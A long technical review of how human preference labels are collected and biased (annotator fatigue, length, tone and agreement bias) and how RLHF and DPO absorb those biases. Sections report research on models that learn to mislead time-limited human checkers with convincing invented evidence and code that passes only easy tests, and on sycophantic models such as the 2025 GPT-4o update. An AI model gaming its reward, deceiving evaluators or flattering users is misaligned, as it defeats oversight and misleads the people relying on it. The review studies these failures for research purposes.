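Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time are likely to have similar energy levels and to interpret borderline cases the same way. When they work days apart, other sessions in between can shift their criteria. Thomas and colleagues describe earlier research that found a similar effect within individuals. Annotators who saw a near-identical copy of a document they had already judged gave it a different label 15% to 24% of the time, and in some collections this became more likely as more time passed.

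However, the Setswana study can't separate the effect of the time gap from the effect of progress through the project. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the last, when the students were preparing for the end of the semester. They may have become less careful for the same reason that they spread out their work. Comparing short and long gaps within each batch would be more informative.

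The table also doesn't show the steady decline that gradual drift would produce. Kappa drops by 0.18 between the first two rows, then stays the same for gaps of up to a day. The students couldn't see one another's labels in the software, but if they sometimes sat together and discussed difficult tweets, that could explain the near-perfect agreement within a minute.

The researchers also looked for "autopilot", where an annotator repeats a label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear rise for two of the three students. But some runs occur by chance. If label $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data and the order is random, the expected run length is

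$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_k p_k^2}.$$

The released dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so runs of the same label would average 1.6 by chance. The longest average runs are only slightly above that, and a batch with more neutral tweets could produce them even if the annotators stayed attentive.

### Nine million annotations with little decline

Other annotators have worked for months without getting noticeably worse. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, examined about nine million image annotations from Amazon's crowdsourcing platform. They followed workers who had completed at least 100 tasks and compared their accuracy at the start and end of their time on the project.

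| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describe part of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Write questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Check other workers' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers who checked questions and answers also became about 25% faster with practice, taking 3.4 seconds per item instead of 4.5. The researchers measured accuracy against the majority vote of other workers, which could hide a decline that everyone shared. But the researchers' own judgements matched the majority on 98.2% of a sample of 1,000 items, and new workers who voted six months later reached the same decision 99.3% of the time.

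Accuracy didn't fully measure effort. Some workers wrote phrases that were correct but so generic that they fitted almost any image, which gave the developer less information. Hata and colleagues classified about 7% of the workers who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions as satisficing in this way.

An experiment with 1,134 people tested whether workers do only what payment requires. Each task contained questions with known answers, and workers had to get either 70% or 96% of their recent ones right for their work to be accepted. Some could see their score and the threshold. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and the threshold did not significantly affect it. However, of the 267 workers who faced the higher threshold and could see their score, 200 stopped working once their score fell below the threshold.

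### Why the findings differ

The studies' results differ partly because they cover different periods. Hata and colleagues tracked workers across their whole time on a task. If accuracy fell every evening and recovered every morning, the averages could still be flat. The Bing analysis measured changes within sessions, where such a decline would show up.

Task difficulty probably matters too. Someone who checks whether an image shows a zebra has few steps to skip. A Bing annotator had to consider whether a page was authoritative and current, and a tired person can assume both without checking. Comparing two long answers is closer to the Bing task, and it may have even more steps to skip, such as reading the second half of a response or looking up a claim.

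Letting workers leave also makes the remaining group look more stable. On Amazon's platform, people could stop whenever they were tired or bored, and the analysis covers only those who stayed for at least 100 tasks. The Setswana project had three students and a fixed number of tweets, so a tired student could postpone the work but not easily pass it to someone else. Preference projects with a small team of specialists may resemble the Setswana project more than an open platform.

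Breaks don't help with every task. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, interrupted some workers with a comic or a short betting game and gave others no break. There were 30 workers for each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Workers rating Wikipedia articles completed more work with either kind of break, but those matching database entries did so only with the comic. When the task was to identify the subjects of images, the game led people to leave, perhaps because it disrupted quick and easy work.

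Neither break significantly changed accuracy or speed. The experiment is small, but it shows why retention is a poor measure of label quality. A break could keep a tired annotator working and so produce more labels without making them more accurate.

### How long does it take to compare two answers?

Few studies of preference data report time per comparison. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read a document, a difficult question about it and two long answers from a language model. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average, with outliers removed to reduce the influence of breaks. When annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the average rose to 455 seconds. The small increase suggests that most of the effort goes into reading and thinking.

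At seven minutes per comparison, an annotator makes about nine an hour, while a worker who takes 3.4 seconds to check a question and answer can do more than 1,000. A decline measured per label on quick tasks therefore can't simply be applied to preference data. Agreement also wasn't strong at the slower pace. CH-Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47 for the choice between answers on 100 items that all four annotators judged.

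Longer responses may make agreement harder to reach. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked six graduate students to compare answers to programming questions from the viewpoint of a particular user. Each student judged 12 pairs on seven criteria, spending about five minutes on each pair. The students agreed on 94% of judgements for the original questions. They agreed less often when the questions were rewritten to suit the user, and the researchers attribute the added difficulty to longer responses.

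This evidence is limited because only eight of the 32 comparisons used rewritten questions, and the rewriting changed what the user asked for as well as the length of the answers. Itzhak and colleagues also selected pairs that were easier to annotate, so 94% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) claims to measure fatigue in preference labelling. Five annotators chose between two responses, five used a five-point scale, and five used sliders to record support and opposition separately. The paper reported "quality degradation" of 0.08 per hour for the simple choice, 0.06 for the scale and 0.03 for the sliders.

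These figures should be treated with caution because the paper doesn't specify which measure degraded, gives no margin of error and has only five people in each group. If 0.08 meant a loss of agreement an hour, the first group's agreement would fall from its average of 0.67 to almost zero in an eight-hour day. The sliders might help because they let annotators express doubt, but differences between the 15 annotators could also explain the result.

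Du also reports 45 seconds per simple choice, about a ninth of the time that CH-Wang and colleagues measured. A developer who sets one time target for both kinds of material would give some annotators more time than they need and others too little to finish reading.

### Time limits and convincing wrong answers

Too little time can cause errors even when annotators are fresh and want to be accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people working under a time limit could recognise a model's wrong answers before and after it had gone through RLHF.

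The researchers used two tasks with known solutions. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Participants had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage available. In the second, a model wrote a program, and participants had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the second, and paid them more for correct judgements.

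The reading task used two reward models. One learned from judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of task, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three setups, but participants approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that participants accepted as correct, rose sharply.

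| Task and reward | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Participants seemed to try at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times. They spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained models' outputs were harder to check. Their arguments were more consistent, and the evidence they invented was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that participants wrote.

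The time limit was the same before and after RLHF, so it can't by itself explain the increase. It may explain why error rates were already high before RLHF. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, and someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through only a fifth of that in three minutes. To measure the effect of time pressure, an experiment would have to randomly assign participants different time limits for the same outputs.

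Hurried training labels weren't necessary for the effect either. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had worked without a time limit, yet false positives rose by 24 points. In the programming task, the researchers built the shortcut into the reward. That makes the result less surprising, but it suggests what happens when labels come from people who have time for only two easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

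The two starting models, Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, are small and old by 2026 standards, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Participants also judged one output at a time, while preference annotators can use one response to spot a mistake in the other. But time pressure would still bias comparison labels. If a mistake takes ten minutes to find and an annotator has three, the label will tend to favour the response that looks right.

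### Telling fatigue, drift and satisficing apart

Time per label is the easiest measurement to collect, but on its own it can't show why it changed. Annotators may speed up because they have learned the task, are tired, or have found out how little work the checks require. A developer also needs to know how accuracy changes and what restores it.

| Cause | Pattern to expect | Measurement that would reveal it |
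|---|---|---|
| Practice | Labels take less time, with no loss of accuracy | Time and accuracy on pairs with known answers |
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls during a session and recovers after rest | Accuracy by time since the last break, with breaks assigned at random |
| Drift | Labels change over weeks, even at the start of a session | Agreement with the annotator's own earlier labels after short and long gaps |
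| Satisficing | Accuracy is low on errors that take effort to find, even early in a session | Accuracy on obvious and hidden errors, with different bonuses for finding them |
| Too little time | Accuracy is low even when annotators are rested and motivated | Accuracy under different time limits, assigned at random |

These tests need pairs in random order. If a developer saves the longest responses for the end of the day, errors caused by their difficulty will look like fatigue. Breaks also need to be assigned at random, because people who choose to rest may differ from those who keep going. Measurements of fatigue and reduced effort can overlap, since a tired annotator may start settling for judgments that seem good enough. If a bonus restored accuracy late in the day, that would show that the annotator could still do the work but had lost motivation.

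Direct evidence takes a long time to collect when answers are long. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% in the first hour to 80% in the fourth, at the usual 5% significance level, would need about 1,440 known-answer pairs from each hour, even if every judgement were independent. Labelling each group of 1,440 would take about 168 hours at 419 seconds per pair, but less than an hour and a half at 3.4 seconds per item. Detecting a larger fall, from 84% to 74%, would take only about 260 pairs per group, or 30 hours per group at the slower rate.

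Developers could use labels they already pay for to check whether agreement falls later in a session or when different annotators label the same pair weeks apart. This would require recording when each annotator opens and submits a pair, which is cheaper than collecting new labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues released the time of every label with their dataset, so other researchers can test explanations that the paper leaves open.

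## Which labelling errors point in one direction, and what do models learn from them?

When annotators make errors under time pressure, they tend to favour the response that looks right, which biases the labels. Collecting more labels averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a bias that annotators share.

### Adding a bias to the Bradley–Terry model

A bias towards length adds a second term to the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula:

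$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(q(x,y_1)-q(x,y_2)+\theta\,[\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)]\big).$$

Here $q$ is the quality the developer wants annotators to judge, $\ell$ is the length of a response, and $\theta$ is the weight annotators give to length. If $\theta=0$, this is the ordinary model.

In the Everest example, the correct answer A has 11 words and the wrong answer B has 31. Suppose A scores 0.5 higher on quality, but annotators add 0.5 to an answer's score for every ten extra words. If length had no effect, they would prefer A 62% of the time. B's 20 extra words add 1.0 to its score, which gives it an advantage of −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5, so annotators prefer B 62% of the time.

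By comparison, annotators who ignore length but flip 20% of their labels at random choose A 57% of the time. The table gives the chance that a majority vote picks the correct answer.

| Labels on the pair | Random flips | Length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 69% | 20% |
| 101 | 93% | Under 1% |
| 1,001 | Over 99% | Practically zero |

A reward model trained on the biased labels can't separate quality from length, because both are properties of the response. The best-fitting scores are $q+\theta\ell$, which put B 0.5 above A. The optimal policy for the RLHF objective, which is also DPO's target, multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ this factor is about 148, so a modest preference in the labels can become a very strong one in the policy.

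Correcting for randomly flipped labels doesn't remove a length bias. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a loss for flips that occur at the same rate on every pair, but a length bias mostly affects pairs of unequal length.

### Length and formatting

Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that longer responses are over-represented among chosen responses, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). A reward model can therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality. The paper also cites a later finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight length skew in the preference data.

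In the human-labelled data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. An average over all pairs can still hide a length bias if most pairs contain responses of similar length.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used MultiPref's human labels to measure how often the longer response won when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. It won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). Responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, beat those without it at almost the same rate. The two results may partly reflect the same preference, since long answers often contain lists.

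When Ferrara and colleagues trained models on these labels with DPO, the bias towards length affected the models' responses more clearly than the bias towards Markdown. A model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's, an increase of a third, and a model with 8 billion parameters added 68 tokens, or 22%. The small model's share of responses with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs, and the larger model's share barely changed.

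Formatting still affected what the models learned. The small model's implicit reward predicted held-out human labels 6.6 percentage points more accurately when only one of the two responses had Markdown than when both or neither did. Counting headings and lists in the model's output would not have revealed this.

Separate reward models can pick up other cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes models that favour bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". Not all current reward models favour long answers, however. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on answers of varying length to school mathematics questions. An older model rewarded verbosity, but some of the best recent ones overcorrected and penalised it.

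### Assertive tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes people miss errors. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either complex or simple language. Separate groups of crowd workers then scored the overall quality of 1,500 outputs, flagged errors in them, and rated their assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 of the examples for each type of error themselves.

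Crowd workers flagged fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The workers flagged more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). People may perceive a good answer as more assertive, so this correlation doesn't show that a confident tone caused the high scores. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, though the researchers knew the purpose of the experiment and weren't independent experts.

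In an earlier part of the study, some crowd workers saw a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The instructions told them to ignore the prompt when checking facts, but they still flagged more factual errors in these responses. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression influenced the later judgements. If so, asking annotators to rate accuracy separately from overall quality won't completely remove a bias towards tone.

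The evidence from trained models is much weaker. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. The models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in human labels. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a model to predict the annotators' choices from these features. It matched 71% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

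No single feature of a response changed its chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points when the other features were held constant. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined whether the user deserved agreement, which the earlier analysis had left open. They used a language model to rate the validity of users' claims and how far each response agreed with them. In a check of 299 examples, the model's ratings of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

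| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, where both responses agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Much of the preference for agreement appears where the user is right. But the Chatbot Arena result on invalid moral claims is large, and a model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

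Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, which may explain part of that result. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that people who label answers to their own questions favour agreement more than other annotators do, because they share the misconception in the question. If they are right, using a product's users as annotators adds a bias towards agreement that filtering out careless users won't remove.

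Reward models provide clearer evidence. Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Developers therefore can't count on labels from non-experts to remove sycophancy.

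Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of questions, the reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score.

Their theory explains how training can amplify such a gap. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.2 above every correction, as it would if annotators preferred agreement just 55% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and agrees 65% of the time. A model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would reach only 7%. The result therefore depends on both the bias in the labels and how often the model agreed before training.

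Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of this effect with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. A larger N made sycophantic answers more common on questions where agreement had the higher average score, and rarer on the others.

Using Claude 2's reward model, Sharma and colleagues also found that best-of-N selection made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, but reinforcement learning increased biased feedback on users' texts. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed too.

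### Position on the screen

The left-hand preference in the Bing experiments suggests that position could also affect preference labels. But a reward model's input includes only the prompt and the responses, not where they appeared on the screen. If the interface shuffles the order, no feature of a response predicts its position, so the model can't learn the bias.

Shuffling the order of the responses is easy and corrects nearly all of the position bias, leaving little noise. Suppose the better response leads by 0.5 in quality and the left-hand position adds another 0.5. The better response then wins 73% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. With shuffling, it wins 61.6% of the time on average, close to the 62.2% it would win without the position effect.

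### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

Later that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* briefly explained that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's longer post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several causes.

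The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

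These were early conclusions, and the post gives no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal. The case therefore makes it plausible that biased feedback contributed, but doesn't show how much. Thumbs ratings also apply to single responses, so this was not a failure of preference pairs themselves.

The failure in evaluation is easier to establish. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. Those results reflected the same kind of immediate approval as the new reward signal, so they were a poor check on it. Afterwards, OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user metrics are favourable.

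### Matched pairs and length controls

The most direct way to measure a bias is with matched pairs, which differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. A developer could take the correct Everest answer and add twenty words that contain no new information. The quality terms in the biased Bradley–Terry model cancel, so the win rate alone determines the bias. If annotators choose the padded copy 62% of the time, their bias towards it is about 0.5 in log-odds.

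Matched pairs are harder to make for friendliness or assertiveness, because changing a response's tone can also change what it claims. Developers can instead look for existing comparisons where people's preferences conflict with the suspected bias. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test that uses Chatbot Arena votes for the shorter response in pairs where the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will do badly on these pairs. But a model that always chose the shorter response would get a perfect score, so developers also need pairs where the longer response was better.

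Developers can also correct for length during training. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) selects training pairs so that the chosen response isn't usually the longer one. It also adds a penalty to the reward model's loss based on the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses.

Correcting for length bias can also remove useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues on balancing the data by length and on giving length a separate output in the reward model. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response.

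Correcting for one feature can also shift the bias to another. Ferrara and colleagues trained a model with R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty. At its published strength, the penalty cut answers to 138 tokens, less than half the length of the reference model's answers. It also raised the share of answers with Markdown to 70%, higher than under ordinary DPO.

To counter the bias towards agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. In the example above, that penalty is 0.2, and it brings agreement back from 65% to 20%. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, however, because a response can endorse a belief by leaving out the objections to it.

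### BA-DPO and the choice that labels leave open

BA-DPO, short for bias-adjusted DPO, puts the biased Bradley–Terry model inside the DPO loss. The developer declares a feature that may bias the labels, such as being much longer than the other response. Each annotator $k$ then gets a bias weight $\theta_k$, which training estimates together with the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k\,[\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

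Here $u$ is the ordinary DPO margin, and $\delta$ is 1 if a response has the declared feature and 0 if it doesn't. The bias term disappears if both responses have the feature or both lack it.

The bias weight changes how much the policy learns from each label. At the start of training, when $u=0$, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. For an annotator with $\theta_k=1$, a pair gets a weight of 0.27 if the annotator preferred the longer response, because the bias already explains part of that choice. It gets 0.73 if the annotator preferred the shorter response, because they chose it in spite of the bias.

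Ferrara and colleagues prove that the labels determine the differences between annotators' biases but not their overall level. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same pairs, and Ana favours long answers by 0.6 more than Ben. One possible explanation is that length adds 0.4 to an answer's real quality, Ben is unbiased and Ana has a bias of 0.6. Another is that length adds nothing, Ben has a bias of 0.4 and Ana has a bias of 1.0. Both explanations give every label the same probability, so collecting more labels from Ana, Ben or anyone else can't show which is correct.

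Someone therefore has to decide how much of the shared preference counts as bias. By default, BA-DPO treats the shared preference as bias and aims to keep the feature about as common as it is in the reference model's answers, which also preserves any bias the reference model already has. A developer can instead set a target, for example that two groups of names should appear equally often.

The researchers first tested the method on labels with a known bias. They added signatures to responses, using first names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the responses, favouring each declared group of names on average. The reference model used names from each group about equally often. After ordinary DPO, the small model gave 96% of the probability to women's names and 99% to names associated with Black people. With one shared bias weight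 per feature, BA-DPO reduced these shares to 55% and 61%. Across both models and both versions of the method, it removed 81% to 95% of the shift.

This test favoured BA-DPO, because the simulated annotators followed the same formula that it assumes. A harder test used 30,847 judgements from MultiPref's 227 real annotators. The table shows the results for length. The gap is the accuracy with which a model's implicit reward predicts held-out labels when the two responses differ clearly in length, minus its accuracy when they don't.

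| Method | Tokens, 0.5B model | Gap | Tokens, 8B model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, one shared weight | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, weight per annotator | 335 | 0.001 | 347 | 0.046 |
| R-DPO, reduced strength | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length. R-DPO removed more, but Ferrara and colleagues interpret its negative gap as a new preference for short answers. It is less clear whether BA-DPO preserved answer quality. The reward model used as judge scored the 8B model 6.1 with BA-DPO and 6.5 with DPO, but it also tended to score longer answers higher.

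Separate weights for each annotator made little difference to the trained policy, which doesn't receive the annotator's identity as input. In the simulation, though, the weights estimated individual bias accurately, correlating at 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values, so a developer could use them to find annotators who need clearer instructions. Neither version of the method removes a bias that nobody has specified. MultiPref is the only dataset with real annotators used to test the method.

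### What if people really want longer or friendlier answers?

Annotators are sometimes right to prefer longer or more agreeable answers. A longer answer can contain more of what a user needs, and agreement is the right response to a correct claim. Style can also be a useful clue, since Hosking and colleagues' own checks found fewer factual errors in responses written in complex language. On MultiPref, BA-DPO estimated a length bias of about 0.8 for the small model, less than the 0.99 in the raw labels, which suggests that longer responses won partly because they were better.

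Users' approval doesn't settle the question, though, because people can like an answer that harms them. The users who tested the GPT-4o update liked it. OpenAI then planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to what users would want once they knew how an answer had turned out.

*One Bias After Another* offers a narrower standard. A reward model may respond to length in general, but extra words alone should never make it prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one. By this standard, annotators in the Everest example who choose the incorrect answer B because it is longer are biased, since they wanted to know the boiling point. Someone who chooses the longer of two correct answers may want more detail.

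BA-DPO with a single length weight treats a preference for length the same way whether the user asked for a boiling point or a detailed history of the Berlin Wall. But the declared feature in the formula can depend on the prompt as well as the response, so a developer could count length as a bias only when a question has a short factual answer. Ferrara and colleagues recommend involving the people affected in decisions about what counts as a bias, because developers can't settle them from the labels.

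## What changes when DPO removes the reward model?

RLHF and DPO start from the same preference labels and fit them, including the wrong ones, with nearly the same loss. RLHF fits a reward model to the labels and then uses it to train the language model, so a developer can check the reward model before that second step. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, which removes that check.

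### The weight of a flipped label

In the Everest pair, response A correctly gives a boiling point of about 70 °C and response B wrongly gives 100 °C. DPO adjusts the policy's parameters by following the gradient of its loss, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

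where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. The last bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The logistic function in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is large when the implicit rewards contradict the label.

Suppose training has produced a margin of 2 in favour of A. If the annotator chose A, the pair gets a weight of $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. If the annotator chose B by mistake, the weight is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, so the wrong label pushes the policy more than seven times as hard as the correct one would.

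| Margin in favour of the better response | Weight of a correct label | Weight of a flipped label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

DPO gives more weight to preference pairs when the model disagrees more strongly with the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROPO* that the weighting is risky, because strong disagreement can also be a sign that the label is wrong.

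The weighting can also keep flipped labels from reversing the margin. If 12% of the labels are flipped across many pairs like this one, then at a margin of 2 the correct labels exert a total push of 0.88 × 0.12 and the flipped ones an opposite push of 0.12 × 0.88, so the margin stops changing. With 20% flipped, it stops at 1.4. The flipped labels shrink the margin but don't reverse it, provided that the policy learns what the pairs have in common, because the pushes don't cancel if it learns each pair separately.

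### Where the two paths separate

A reward model weights its training pairs in the same way. The gradient of its loss is

$$\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}_R=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_l)-r_\phi(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

so at a margin of 2 it also gives a correct label 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88. Random flips distort both methods' ideal solutions equally, too. Liang and colleagues prove that if a share $\eta$ of labels is flipped, the best DPO solution predicts a preference probability of

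$$P_\eta=P^*+(1-2P^*)\,\eta$$

instead of the true $P^*$. Their theorem is about DPO, but the same calculation holds for a reward model with enough data, since it minimises the same kind of loss. With 20% of labels flipped, true margins of 1, 2 and 4 become about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3. Strong preferences shrink the most and end up looking much like moderate ones.

DPO differs after the update because the mistaken click on B has already changed the policy. It has lowered the probability of A as a whole, including the correct remark about air pressure, and raised the probability of B. The same parameters produce every other answer, so the policy may also become slightly more likely to tell a climber that altitude doesn't affect cooking.

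In RLHF, a wrong preference label initially changes only the reward model's scores. It affects the policy only if it changes how the reward model ranks the new answers that the policy writes during PPO. Correct labels on similar questions may outweigh the error. If they don't, PPO will reinforce it in answers that no annotator has read.

### What a developer can do with a separate reward model

RLHF trains the reward model in a separate stage, so a developer can test it on held-out preference pairs before using it to train the policy. If it does badly, the developer can replace it, or combine it with other reward models and treat scores as less reliable where the models disagree. The reward model can also score responses that aren't in the dataset.

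Basic DPO trains only on the recorded pairs, so any checking and filtering has to happen in the dataset. A developer can still test DPO's implicit reward on held-out pairs, but by then the policy has already trained on the labels, and fixing a problem means correcting the data and training again. Retraining takes less memory than it would with classic RLHF, which keeps four models in memory at once while DPO needs two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*.

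Passing a test on held-out pairs also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a better policy. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) built four reward models and used each to train the same 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with PPO. They measured each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, and how much the starting model improved when the reward model picked the best of several responses. The last column shows the trained policy's average score over 11 benchmarks, grouped into six categories.

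| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from picking the best response | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback data | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback data | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

Among the smaller reward models, the one that scored almost 19 points higher on RewardBench produced a slightly worse policy. The PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback, which may have favoured the reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone. Still, a developer who chose by RewardBench would have picked the one whose policy had the lowest average score. The choice of reward model mattered most for school mathematics, where accuracy ranged from 51% to 58%. Developers can use a held-out test to detect a broken reward model, but it is a poor way to choose among several that work.

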